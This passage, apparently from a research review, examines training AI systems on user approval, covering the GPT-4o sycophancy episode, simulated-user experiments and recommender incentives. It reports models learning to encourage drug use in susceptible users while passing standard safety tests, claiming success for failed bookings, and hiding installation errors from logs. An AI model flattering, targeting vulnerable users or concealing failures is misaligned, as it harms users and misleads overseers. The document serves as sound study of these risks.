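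OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. It says that each change may have contributed, that user ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. It has not published the weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

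Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a firmer conclusion from inside the company in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that the teams who examined the update found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. These included the March version to which the company had just returned, so the signal added in April cannot account for all of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

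*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of training in other models, whose training process is fully public. It found that sycophancy arises mainly while a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a reward can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it makes it less likely that user ratings alone create sycophancy. The finding also makes developers more responsible, because they choose the examples and the weights and gain from the extra engagement.

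The episode tests the predictions about human ratings better than it tests the others. Thumbs ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they became a worse guide once they had more influence over training. Honesty suffered because the new signal did not measure it, even though OpenAI's published guidelines required it. The episode shows little about how the damage grows with optimisation, because OpenAI has described the signal at only one strength.

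### Periodic retraining and continuous learning

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. For each one, engineers trained candidates, tested them and released a fixed version, so the model did not learn while people talked to it. The April update went out because most of the release checks had looked good. Meta's training on heart reactions also ran in batches, each taking one to two days on logged conversations. Composer's five-hour cycle is much closer to continuous learning.

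Periodic retraining and continuous learning create the same incentive, because a reply that wins approval earns reward whether the next update comes in five hours or two months. But a fault can spread further in a continuous learner before somebody notices it. A company that retrains periodically has time to inspect each version and can restore a fixed earlier one. In a continuous learner, each version's flattery affects the ratings that train the next version within hours. The Meta and OpenAI cases are therefore good evidence about approval as a reward, but they do not show how quickly a continuous learner would exploit it.

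### Whether users really reward flattery

A chatbot earns more reward by flattering people only if they rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. Users preferred the sycophantic replies, so the researchers warn that training on positive feedback can make models more sycophantic.

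Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down during ordinary use. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude could have distorted a user's beliefs, made value judgments on the user's behalf or taken over a personal decision. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, declare a partner "toxic" or write a break-up message for the user to send. The flagged conversations received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

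Ratings fell when users recognised the harm. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted on Claude's words or judgment against their own values, often with expressions of regret. It stayed above average in conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because those users did not know it was false. Training on thumbs ratings may therefore reward harms that users never notice, even though the ratings can reflect harms that users notice in time.

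The data are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who seek reassurance may also give more thumbs-up ratings whatever the chatbot says.

### Training on simulated users

To find out whether approval causes harmful behaviour, researchers have to train a model on it and observe what changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because exposing real people to the results would have been unethical and expensive. Their experiment is closer to online learning than either company's training was, because each version of the model produced the conversations used to train the next.

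Training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In the others, they asked for help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or opinions on politics. After each round, training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

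At first, harmful replies could earn good ratings from every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it claimed success and earned good ratings because users could not see the error. Ratings rose while the behaviour got worse, as the prediction about over-optimisation would suggest. The experiment also directly tested the effect of omitting a goal, because the reward included users' immediate satisfaction but not their later welfare.

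Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-use setting and others like it with only 2% of users susceptible. The other 98% gave higher ratings to sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It could recognise the susceptible users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent, but the result held when the notes omitted these descriptions.

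A small calculation shows why singling people out pays. Suppose a reply earns +1 if it suits the user's taste and −1 if it does not. Sound advice for everyone then earns on average

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96,$$

and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. A model that tells the two groups apart earns 1. The gain over sound advice is only 0.04, but nothing in the reward counts against it. An operator who looked at averages over all users would see slightly better ratings and almost no change in behaviour.

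### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the model scored better on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The second mitigation was to have another language model judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This filter helped in several settings, but none of its four versions was consistently the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the political and drug-use settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones the judge let through.

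Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

### What simulation leaves uncertain

The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers instructed them to. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are or whether they would press the thumbs-up button. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting in which users ask about trying something harmful is unrealistic.

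Simulated feedback is also much more plentiful. Each simulated conversation had a rating, while Meta's users gave hearts to one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were susceptible and gave hearts as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set would be theirs. It is an open question whether a reward model could identify their preferences from so few examples.

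Sharma and colleagues found that, in real conversations, potentially disempowering replies became more common as users showed more signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. This is indirect evidence of targeting, but a chatbot that agreed with everybody equally would produce much the same pattern, because vulnerable people ask for different things.

The most direct follow-up is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026). They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the same settings. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. In the therapy-style setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). In the settings involving advice on harmful actions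 and political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72, respectively).

To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The link became strongly negative only when the model was also given an explicit description of the user's vulnerability and could no longer infer it from validation-seeking writing. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting hints, which adds to the mixed evidence on whether more capable learners do more damage.

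Safety training offered some protection. Two mid-sized models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots of the same size as those two models hardly did so. But the protection was hard to assess in advance. Three models from one family initially treated susceptible users no differently from others, and one of them later became worse than the smallest models in that family.

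The training method matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model could only learn harmful behaviour that it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations with different prompts, which let a single unusual reply influence the update. A live service normally generates one reply per request, as Composer does, so it may lack the protection of comparing several. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold with ratings from real people or in the largest models.

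### The case for user feedback

Paid annotators, the usual alternative to user ratings, are also a proxy. Han and colleagues point out that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. Annotators also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three of them compare the same pairs of replies and trained reward models on the results. The best basic reward model correctly predicted a randomly chosen annotator's preference 60.2% of the time, up from 59.0% before training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

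Annotators' preferences can also go out of date. One of Meta's reward models, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, was right only 50.3% of the time on live-chat comparisons from the following month, about the same as chance. User reactions, by contrast, arrive continuously, cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for. An operator who ignored them would lose useful information about failures.

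Annotators have one advantage over users as a source of reward. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the feedback, the model can use the conversation to adapt to the individual.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Using this model as the reward is better than using raw thumbs-up ratings, which favoured disempowering conversations, but it does not protect users from them.

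Meta's figures for hearts give only weak support to the best argument for using reactions as a reward, which is that they predict whether people stay. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of giving hearts goes with 8% higher odds of staying, but the most aggressive training raised the average rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds would rise by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the trained versions stayed longer, and they suspect that constant farewells may harm engagement in the long run.

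Rewarding return visits instead of approval could still encourage sycophancy. Return visits are an obvious way to measure long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to give much more weight after the GPT-4o episode. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who tried the sycophantic version before its release were more likely to come back to it every day.

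## Users who cannot see the result, and users whom the system changes

People who rate a chatbot's reply can read it. But when an agent changes a booking or installs software, much of the result sits in a database or log that the user never opens, so the user's feedback cannot reflect it. Recommenders raise a different problem because they can gradually change what people like, and so change the reactions from which their reward is computed.

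### Turning replies into rewards

Few users press a rating button, but most send another message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses these messages to train the personal assistant OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with files and tools on the user's own computer. The assistant's language model runs on a server, which treats each new message as a reaction to the previous step.

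A second language model, the judge, receives the assistant's output and the user's next message. Its instructions are to return +1 if the user thanks the assistant or simply moves on, −1 if the user asks it to redo or change something or repeats the original request, and 0 if the message is ambiguous. If the message also explains what the assistant should have done, the judge condenses the explanation into a hint of one to three sentences. The system then trains the assistant to respond as it would have with the hint in its prompt, much as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. A training step follows every 16 samples.

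Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher who wanted friendly ones. When all three shared one model, the model took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn to meet each user's wishes without being told them. Training on the scores alone took 14.1 sessions, and training on the hints alone took 29.7.

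Each of these wishes is about something visible on the page. Under their prompts, the simulated teaching assistant and teacher have not read the homework, so they can ask for longer or warmer comments but cannot object to a wrong grade. The main result counts sessions and does not measure grading accuracy. In one example, training turned the comment "Correct answer: 189 hours." into several lines of praise, including "Brilliant work!" The student's answer was right, but a teacher who had not read it would have been just as happy with warm praise for a wrong answer.

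The judge's rule about thanks can fail in two ways. A polite user may give up, say thank you and leave, and the judge then misclassifies the thanks as satisfaction. Or the user may sincerely believe that a failed task succeeded, so the judge rewards the failure even though it has classified the reaction correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, but a filter for bad intentions would not catch sincere thanks for a failed task.

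### Polite users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested both failures in 127 simulated deployments. Most lasted 14 days, and the longest lasted a year. Each day, a small language model attempted 30 tasks. Each night, a judge chose the attempts worth learning from, and training made the model more likely to repeat them. This is closer to imitation than to the reinforcement learning described so far, but the judge's verdict serves as a reward.

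Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and scored about 13 out of 100 before training. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing the lessons.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
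| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged their own work improved to an average score of 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. Five models that also received user feedback continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5. In a year-long run judged by the true outcome, scores stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. The difference may be partly because models judged by anything other than the true outcome also got a second try at failed tasks and trained on comparisons between the two attempts.

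The model had to learn a simple skill, which was to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of test tasks and ran out of steps in the rest. When rewarded for the true outcome, it learned to complete a purchase 99% of the time, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying.

Kongsilp then built a separate model to read users' reactions. This reader receives the request and the user's reaction, but never the assistant's work. It stays fixed throughout a run, so the learner cannot change it. The reader went through three versions.

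Version 1 was trained on the satisfaction labels in a single dataset. With simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome, four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14. But it also gave the maximum score to the message "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own".

Version 2 learned from a wider range of reactions, which a 32-billion-parameter model had labelled. The simulated users now behaved more like people, giving clear thanks or complaints but also vague replies and polite farewells after a failure. Two runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, when each had learned from one to three attempts that ended with a shopper politely giving up. One shopper asked for men's loafers under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence.

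Version 3 scores a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome runs, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. These results somewhat overstate how well version 3 works, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing version 2 fail and put a nearly identical give-up in its labelling guide.

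Over the following weeks, the four good runs also declined. By day 60 they scored between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp leaves the cause open because some version 1 runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. A larger reader may not solve the politeness problem, since the 32-billion-parameter model misread about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions, even though it had written them.

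Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, or −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp points out that the relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The first night gives a fairer comparison because every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Among the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that model had never accepted a lesson. A reader accepted at most six lessons that night, so one failure could make up much of the training. A service with millions of users is unlikely to collapse overnight from a few misread goodbyes, but it would learn from failures that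 users thanked it for, in proportion to how common they are.

### Customers who believe the task succeeded

WebShop's simulated shoppers always knew whether their purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which another language model plays the customer. The customer sees the conversation but not the database where the agent changes bookings and orders.

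Before any training, the version 3 reader detected approval at the end of 34 of 292 conversations, and 20 of those 34 tasks had failed. The reader had classified the customers' messages correctly, since they were thanking the agent for work they believed it had done. In a later run, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not complete the task, and the customer said "C'est parfait". The reader gave this reply the top score with 99% confidence.

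Over 30 days of nightly training, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Models with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from reactions fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Models of the same size that learned from true outcomes also declined, to 13%, apparently because most of their successes came from airline tasks and they lost ability elsewhere. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models that learned from reactions finished at 2% and those that learned from true outcomes finished at 35%. The smaller models had few accepted examples to train on, and their performance on the tasks they practised hardly changed.

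Approval can be informative and still produce bad lessons if failures are common. In retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. Suppose the model succeeds 11% of the time, as the larger one did in retail at the start. The share of real successes among its lessons is then

$$\frac{0.11 \times 0.50}{0.11 \times 0.50 + 0.89 \times 0.06} \approx 0.51.$$

Almost half the lessons are failures, even though approval is eight times as likely after a success. In airline tasks, however, approval was more likely after a failure (30%) than after a success (6%). This is probably partly because some airline tasks succeed only if the agent refuses the request, and customers have little reason to be pleased with a refusal.

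All of these users were simulated, and the models were tiny by current standards. Real customers may complain later, when they find out that their flights were never cancelled, but that feedback arrives after the night's training.

### What a partly informed rater rewards

Kongsilp's models repeated failures that they had first produced by chance. Training a learner to maximise approval can also favour hidden failures over visible ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens.

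They assume that the learner has full information about the situation and that the rater sees only part of it. From that part, the rater forms beliefs about what happened and prefers the behaviour that seems best on average. Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have to the rater. Ordinary training on such ratings maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two differ by

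$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-,$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy looks better to the rater than the optimal policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the trained policy is actually worse than the optimal one, and the rater underestimates it less, as when an assistant spends effort proving its work is good instead of doing more of it.

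They prove that if training on ratings yields a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy would not have won on ratings, then the trained policy shows at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the rater. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This means that $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

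The main example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The user sees only a log. Successful installations always appear in it, but the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out. Working drivers add 1 point and working CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the error.

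Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log does not mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried (a total of 1) and that it hid a failure (a total of −5), so the user expects an average total of −2.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value | Value as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
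| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, although showing them is better. If hiding an error loses $r$ points on top of those lost to the failure, hiding looks better whenever the user puts the probability that a silent log conceals a failure below $5/(5+r)$. Here $r$ is 1, so showing the error would look better only if the user were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

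More suspicion does not always help. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but this user estimates its value at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the user estimates that correctly. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error looks better to the user than silence, a behavior called overjustification.

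Lang and colleagues tried to correct the problem by giving the training algorithm an accurate description of the user's beliefs. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. To do this in practice, an operator would have to know what each user infers from a silent log. Even with that knowledge, the ratings would lack some information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings can reveal the user's opinion of each case separately.

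The theorem describes the best policy when a rater with consistent beliefs gives unlimited ratings. It therefore shows that an incentive exists, but does not predict how often real systems will act on it. The simulated booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues did act on it, claiming success when bookings had failed.

Operators can also take the verdict from a source with access to the result. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, did this with banking tasks from the same family of tests that Kongsilp used. They left the language model unchanged but had it write lessons into an external memory after each conversation, based on a check of the final database. With only a correct-or-incorrect verdict, the agent's success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When the agent also received the right sequence of actions after each failure, its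 success rate was 2.6 times as high as without the memory. The agent met every task four times, so it could reuse a recorded solution, and the verdicts were always right. Tablan and colleagues were also testing their own company's product. Their results still suggest that an agent can learn a lot from customer-service conversations when the verdict doesn't depend on the customer.

### The incentive to change users

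Everything so far assumes that users want the same things before and after using the system, but recommendations can change their tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that operators judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better or by changing its audience until clicks are easier to predict, and operators cannot tell from the score which it has done. It might change the audience by strengthening people's interest in one subject or by driving away readers with unusual tastes.

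A learner with a long horizon gains the most from changing users' preferences. Suppose a viewer's interest in cooking is 0.6 and in politics 0.5, and that the reward for a video equals the viewer's interest in its subject. Each politics video raises the viewer's interest in politics by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, while cooking videos change nothing. A learner that considers only the next video shows cooking and earns 60 points over 100 videos. One that plans ahead shows politics and earns about 97, because the viewer's interest reaches the maximum after ten videos. The reward does not record this change in the viewer's tastes.

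*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement have an incentive to change users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones.

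Krueger and colleagues found that a learner can still act for the sake of later rewards when its discount factor $\gamma$ is set to 0, an obvious precaution meant to make it ignore everything after the current step. In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, much as shaping a user's tastes would raise later rewards. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ should always defect, but a standard value-learning algorithm kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It rarely switched actions, so it mostly compared repeated cooperation, which earns 0 per step, with repeated defection, which earns −0.5.

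Selection among learners had a similar effect. In population-based training, developers train several learners side by side and regularly replace the worst with copies of the best. Each learner may be short-sighted, but the procedure favours those whose earlier actions improved their later conditions. Similarly, a company that tests several recommenders for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement could end up choosing one that changes its users, even if none of them plans ahead.

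Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article increased a reader's interest in its subject, and readers came back more often when the articles suited them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Because the researchers had built the drift into the simulation, their finding is that the training method increased it. They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

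Deciding which changes are harmful is hard, since people's tastes also change without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues propose comparing a user's preferences with a "safe" path, such as the one they would probably follow if the recommendations were random. If $x_t$ is the item that the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ describes the user's preferences under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ describes them on the safe path, the distance is

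$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\bigr].$$

Each product is the engagement the item would get under those preferences. If the safe path in the politics example leaves the viewer's interest at 0.5, the 100 videos score 97 points under the changed preferences and would have scored 50 under the safe ones, so $D$ is about 47.

In simulation, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one on a measure of this kind. The short-sighted recommender pushed users towards the same tastes less strongly, but still scored 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for unwanted shifts. A model trained on past interactions predicted users' changing preferences almost as well as one that used the simulator's own rules. The measure is deliberately cautious and would also flag welcome changes, such as somebody discovering jazz. Carroll and colleagues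 noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this unwanted influence occurs in practice.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Engagement can be a poor reward even if nobody's tastes change. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person with the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed, and asked participants about both. The political tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger and hostility towards the other side than those in the chronological feed, and left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Participants did not prefer them to the political tweets in the chronological feed.

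When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility but risked showing people more of their own side's views, so stated wishes are also an imperfect proxy. The experiment compared feeds at one point in time, so it provides evidence of a gap between engagement and people's wishes, but little evidence about whether the ranking had changed those wishes.

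### Kuaishou's case for direct feedback

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, argues the opposite, that rewards based on users' real behaviour "avoid the issue of reward hacking". It describes a recommender that runs in two apps with 400 million daily users. An earlier version learned from a reward model that combined predictions of several user reactions, and the report argues that such a learner can exploit the reward model's errors.

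The new reward is based on how long somebody watches a video. Watching time alone would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same person's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. The top quarter of viewings in a training batch get a reward of +1, and viewings where the user marks the video as disliked get −1. All others get 0, so the system isn't penalised for showing a boring video unless the user marks it as disliked.

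The team compared the two kinds of reward in live A/B tests. Each figure below is the change relative to the earlier recommender in the main Kuaishou app.

| | Reward model | Watching-time feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

The learner trained on direct feedback did slightly better on time spent in the app, which the team considers the most important measure, but the learner trained on the reward model did much better on every interaction in the table. The team explains that each learner improved most on what its reward measured, which is reasonable but unrelated to reward hacking. If the learner trained on the reward model had been exploiting that model's errors, its reward-model score should have risen while users' real reactions stayed flat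 or got worse. Users' real reactions improved on every reported measure, and the report gives no reward-model scores for comparison.

Direct feedback does remove one gap between the reward and the true objective, because real watching time cannot contain a reward model's prediction errors. Another gap remains, because people can watch a video without being glad they did. Meta's heart reactions were also real feedback that did not always measure satisfaction, since people left hearts when they said goodbye.

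Another test supports training on fresh data from the system's own recommendations. When the learner trained only on videos that Kuaishou's older recommender had chosen, watching time in the main app rose by 1.05%, but comments fell by 5.0% and forwards by 2.2%, as expected when a reward leaves out goals that compete with it. After the team added data from the new recommender's own choices (on-policy data), watching time rose by 0.65%, comments by 6.4% and forwards by 3.4%. On-policy data may therefore repair some of the damage from a narrow reward, although the team does not explain in detail why it did so here.

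In the main week-long trial of the complete system, time spent rose by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in the lighter version. The company's seven-day retention measure rose by less than 0.07% in both. A smaller trial sent all of its users' requests to the new recommender. Comments in the main app rose by 29%, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 45% there and by 37% in the lighter app. "Cluster density", presumably a measure of how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 12% and 8% respectively. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls these changes a critical challenge. They may not all come from the reward, because the new recommender also had a different architecture, but they harmed something that the reward did not measure. The learner also gets less data on unfamiliar videos, so it has less chance of discovering that people would enjoy them.

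Watching time, likes, comments and time spent in the app all measure engagement, so we cannot tell from these trials whether people were better off. Lyft's cancellation and rating figures were more informative about that. Kuaishou could have asked viewers which videos they were glad to have seen, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets. A week is also too short to detect a gradual change in what people like. The reward compares each viewing with the same person's history, so it would adjust to such a change as it happened. If people developed stronger tastes for the videos that the recommender favours, this would appear in the results as more time spent in the app.

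## Explanation tools for reinforcement learning, and how people fared with them

Cursor found Composer's exploits through monitoring, and users exposed GPT-4o's flattery after its release. Explanation tools offer another way to look for a faulty reward. They show why a learner acts as it does or what it is aiming at, so an engineer might notice the wrong aim before the results turn bad. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on such tools and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action.

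Many of the reward functions described so far are sums of several terms. For these, the most direct tool is *reward decomposition*, which keeps the terms separate during learning.

### One value function per reward channel

An ordinary learner receives only the total reward. Its value function may rate adding a server one point above changing nothing, but an engineer cannot tell from that number what the learner expects to gain or lose. With reward decomposition, the developer splits the reward into channels, such as user satisfaction and cost, and the system learns a separate value function $Q_c$ for each channel $c$. It then chooses the action with the highest sum:

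$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose the web application is getting busy and the estimates are as follows.

| Action | Satisfaction | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| Change nothing | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The learner adds a server because it predicts that satisfaction will rise by three points and cost by two. An operator who thinks this is a bad trade-off has a reason to change the weights.

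The channels do not learn independently. After a step that earns $r_c$ in a channel and leads to state $s'$, the system moves that channel's estimate towards

$$r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s', a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest *sum* in the new state. Each value function therefore estimates how much its channel will earn if the learner as a whole makes all the later decisions. Adding these targets across the channels gives the target that an ordinary learner would have used, so in principle the split does not change what the system learns to do.

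Researchers first used decomposition to speed up learning. They later used it for explanation, usually as a chart with one bar per channel for each action.

### How XRL-DINE selects and displays decisions

The bars can explain any decision an engineer asks about, but a live system makes too many decisions for anyone to inspect them all. Feit and colleagues therefore combined decomposition with interestingness elements, a technique that picks out notable moments in a learner's history without explaining them. The result, XRL-DINE, is built for self-adaptive systems and has three displays.

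The "Important Interaction" display flags decisions that conflict with the action values of one channel. For each channel, the tool measures how unequal the values of the available actions are. It flags the decision if this inequality exceeds a threshold $\rho$ and the learner did not take the channel's highest-valued action. A channel with nearly equal action values never triggers a flag, even if another action had a slightly higher value than the one taken.

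In a later version, Metzger and colleagues added a written explanation of which action would have been best for the neglected goal and which goal dominated the decision instead. They also renamed the display "Uncertain Action", which is confusing because one action can score much higher on a single channel even when the sum across channels makes another action the clear choice.

The "Reward Channel Extremum" display marks peaks and troughs in the expected reward. At every step, the tool predicts the state that each possible action would lead to and compares its value with that of the current state. It marks a peak if every predicted state is worse by more than a second threshold, $\varphi$, and a trough if every one is better by more than $\varphi$. The learner has no model of its environment, so XRL-DINE makes these predictions with an extra neural network trained on the system's recorded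 history, and the reliability of the peaks and troughs depends on that network.

The third display, "Reward Channel Dominance", is the bar chart. Its absolute version plots the channel values unchanged. The relative version subtracts each channel's worst value from all of that channel's values, leaving only the part that can affect the choice. In the server example, the relative satisfaction values would be 3 and 0, and the relative cost values 0 and 2.

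A dashboard shows all this on a timeline, alongside the system's measurements and the learner's actions. Developers can adjust both thresholds while the system runs. Over 62,000 time steps, the share of decisions flagged ranged from almost none to all, depending on $\rho$. Feit and colleagues used the number of flags as a rough measure of the burden on the developer, but did not measure whether the flagged decisions were the ones a developer most needed to see.

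XRL-DINE works only for learners that have a value function $Q(s,a)$. Policy gradient methods, like the one behind Cursor's Tab, don't use one, so the tool has nothing to plot. Metzger and colleagues point out that these methods also cope better with a changing environment, because they keep varying their actions. A value-based learner usually experiments less as it learns, so someone has to notice when the environment changes and make it experiment more. The tool is therefore unavailable for a type of learner well suited to live use. Lyft's matcher has a value function, but its reward is driver earnings alone, so the tool would plot only one bar.

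### A rise in traffic at the simulated web application

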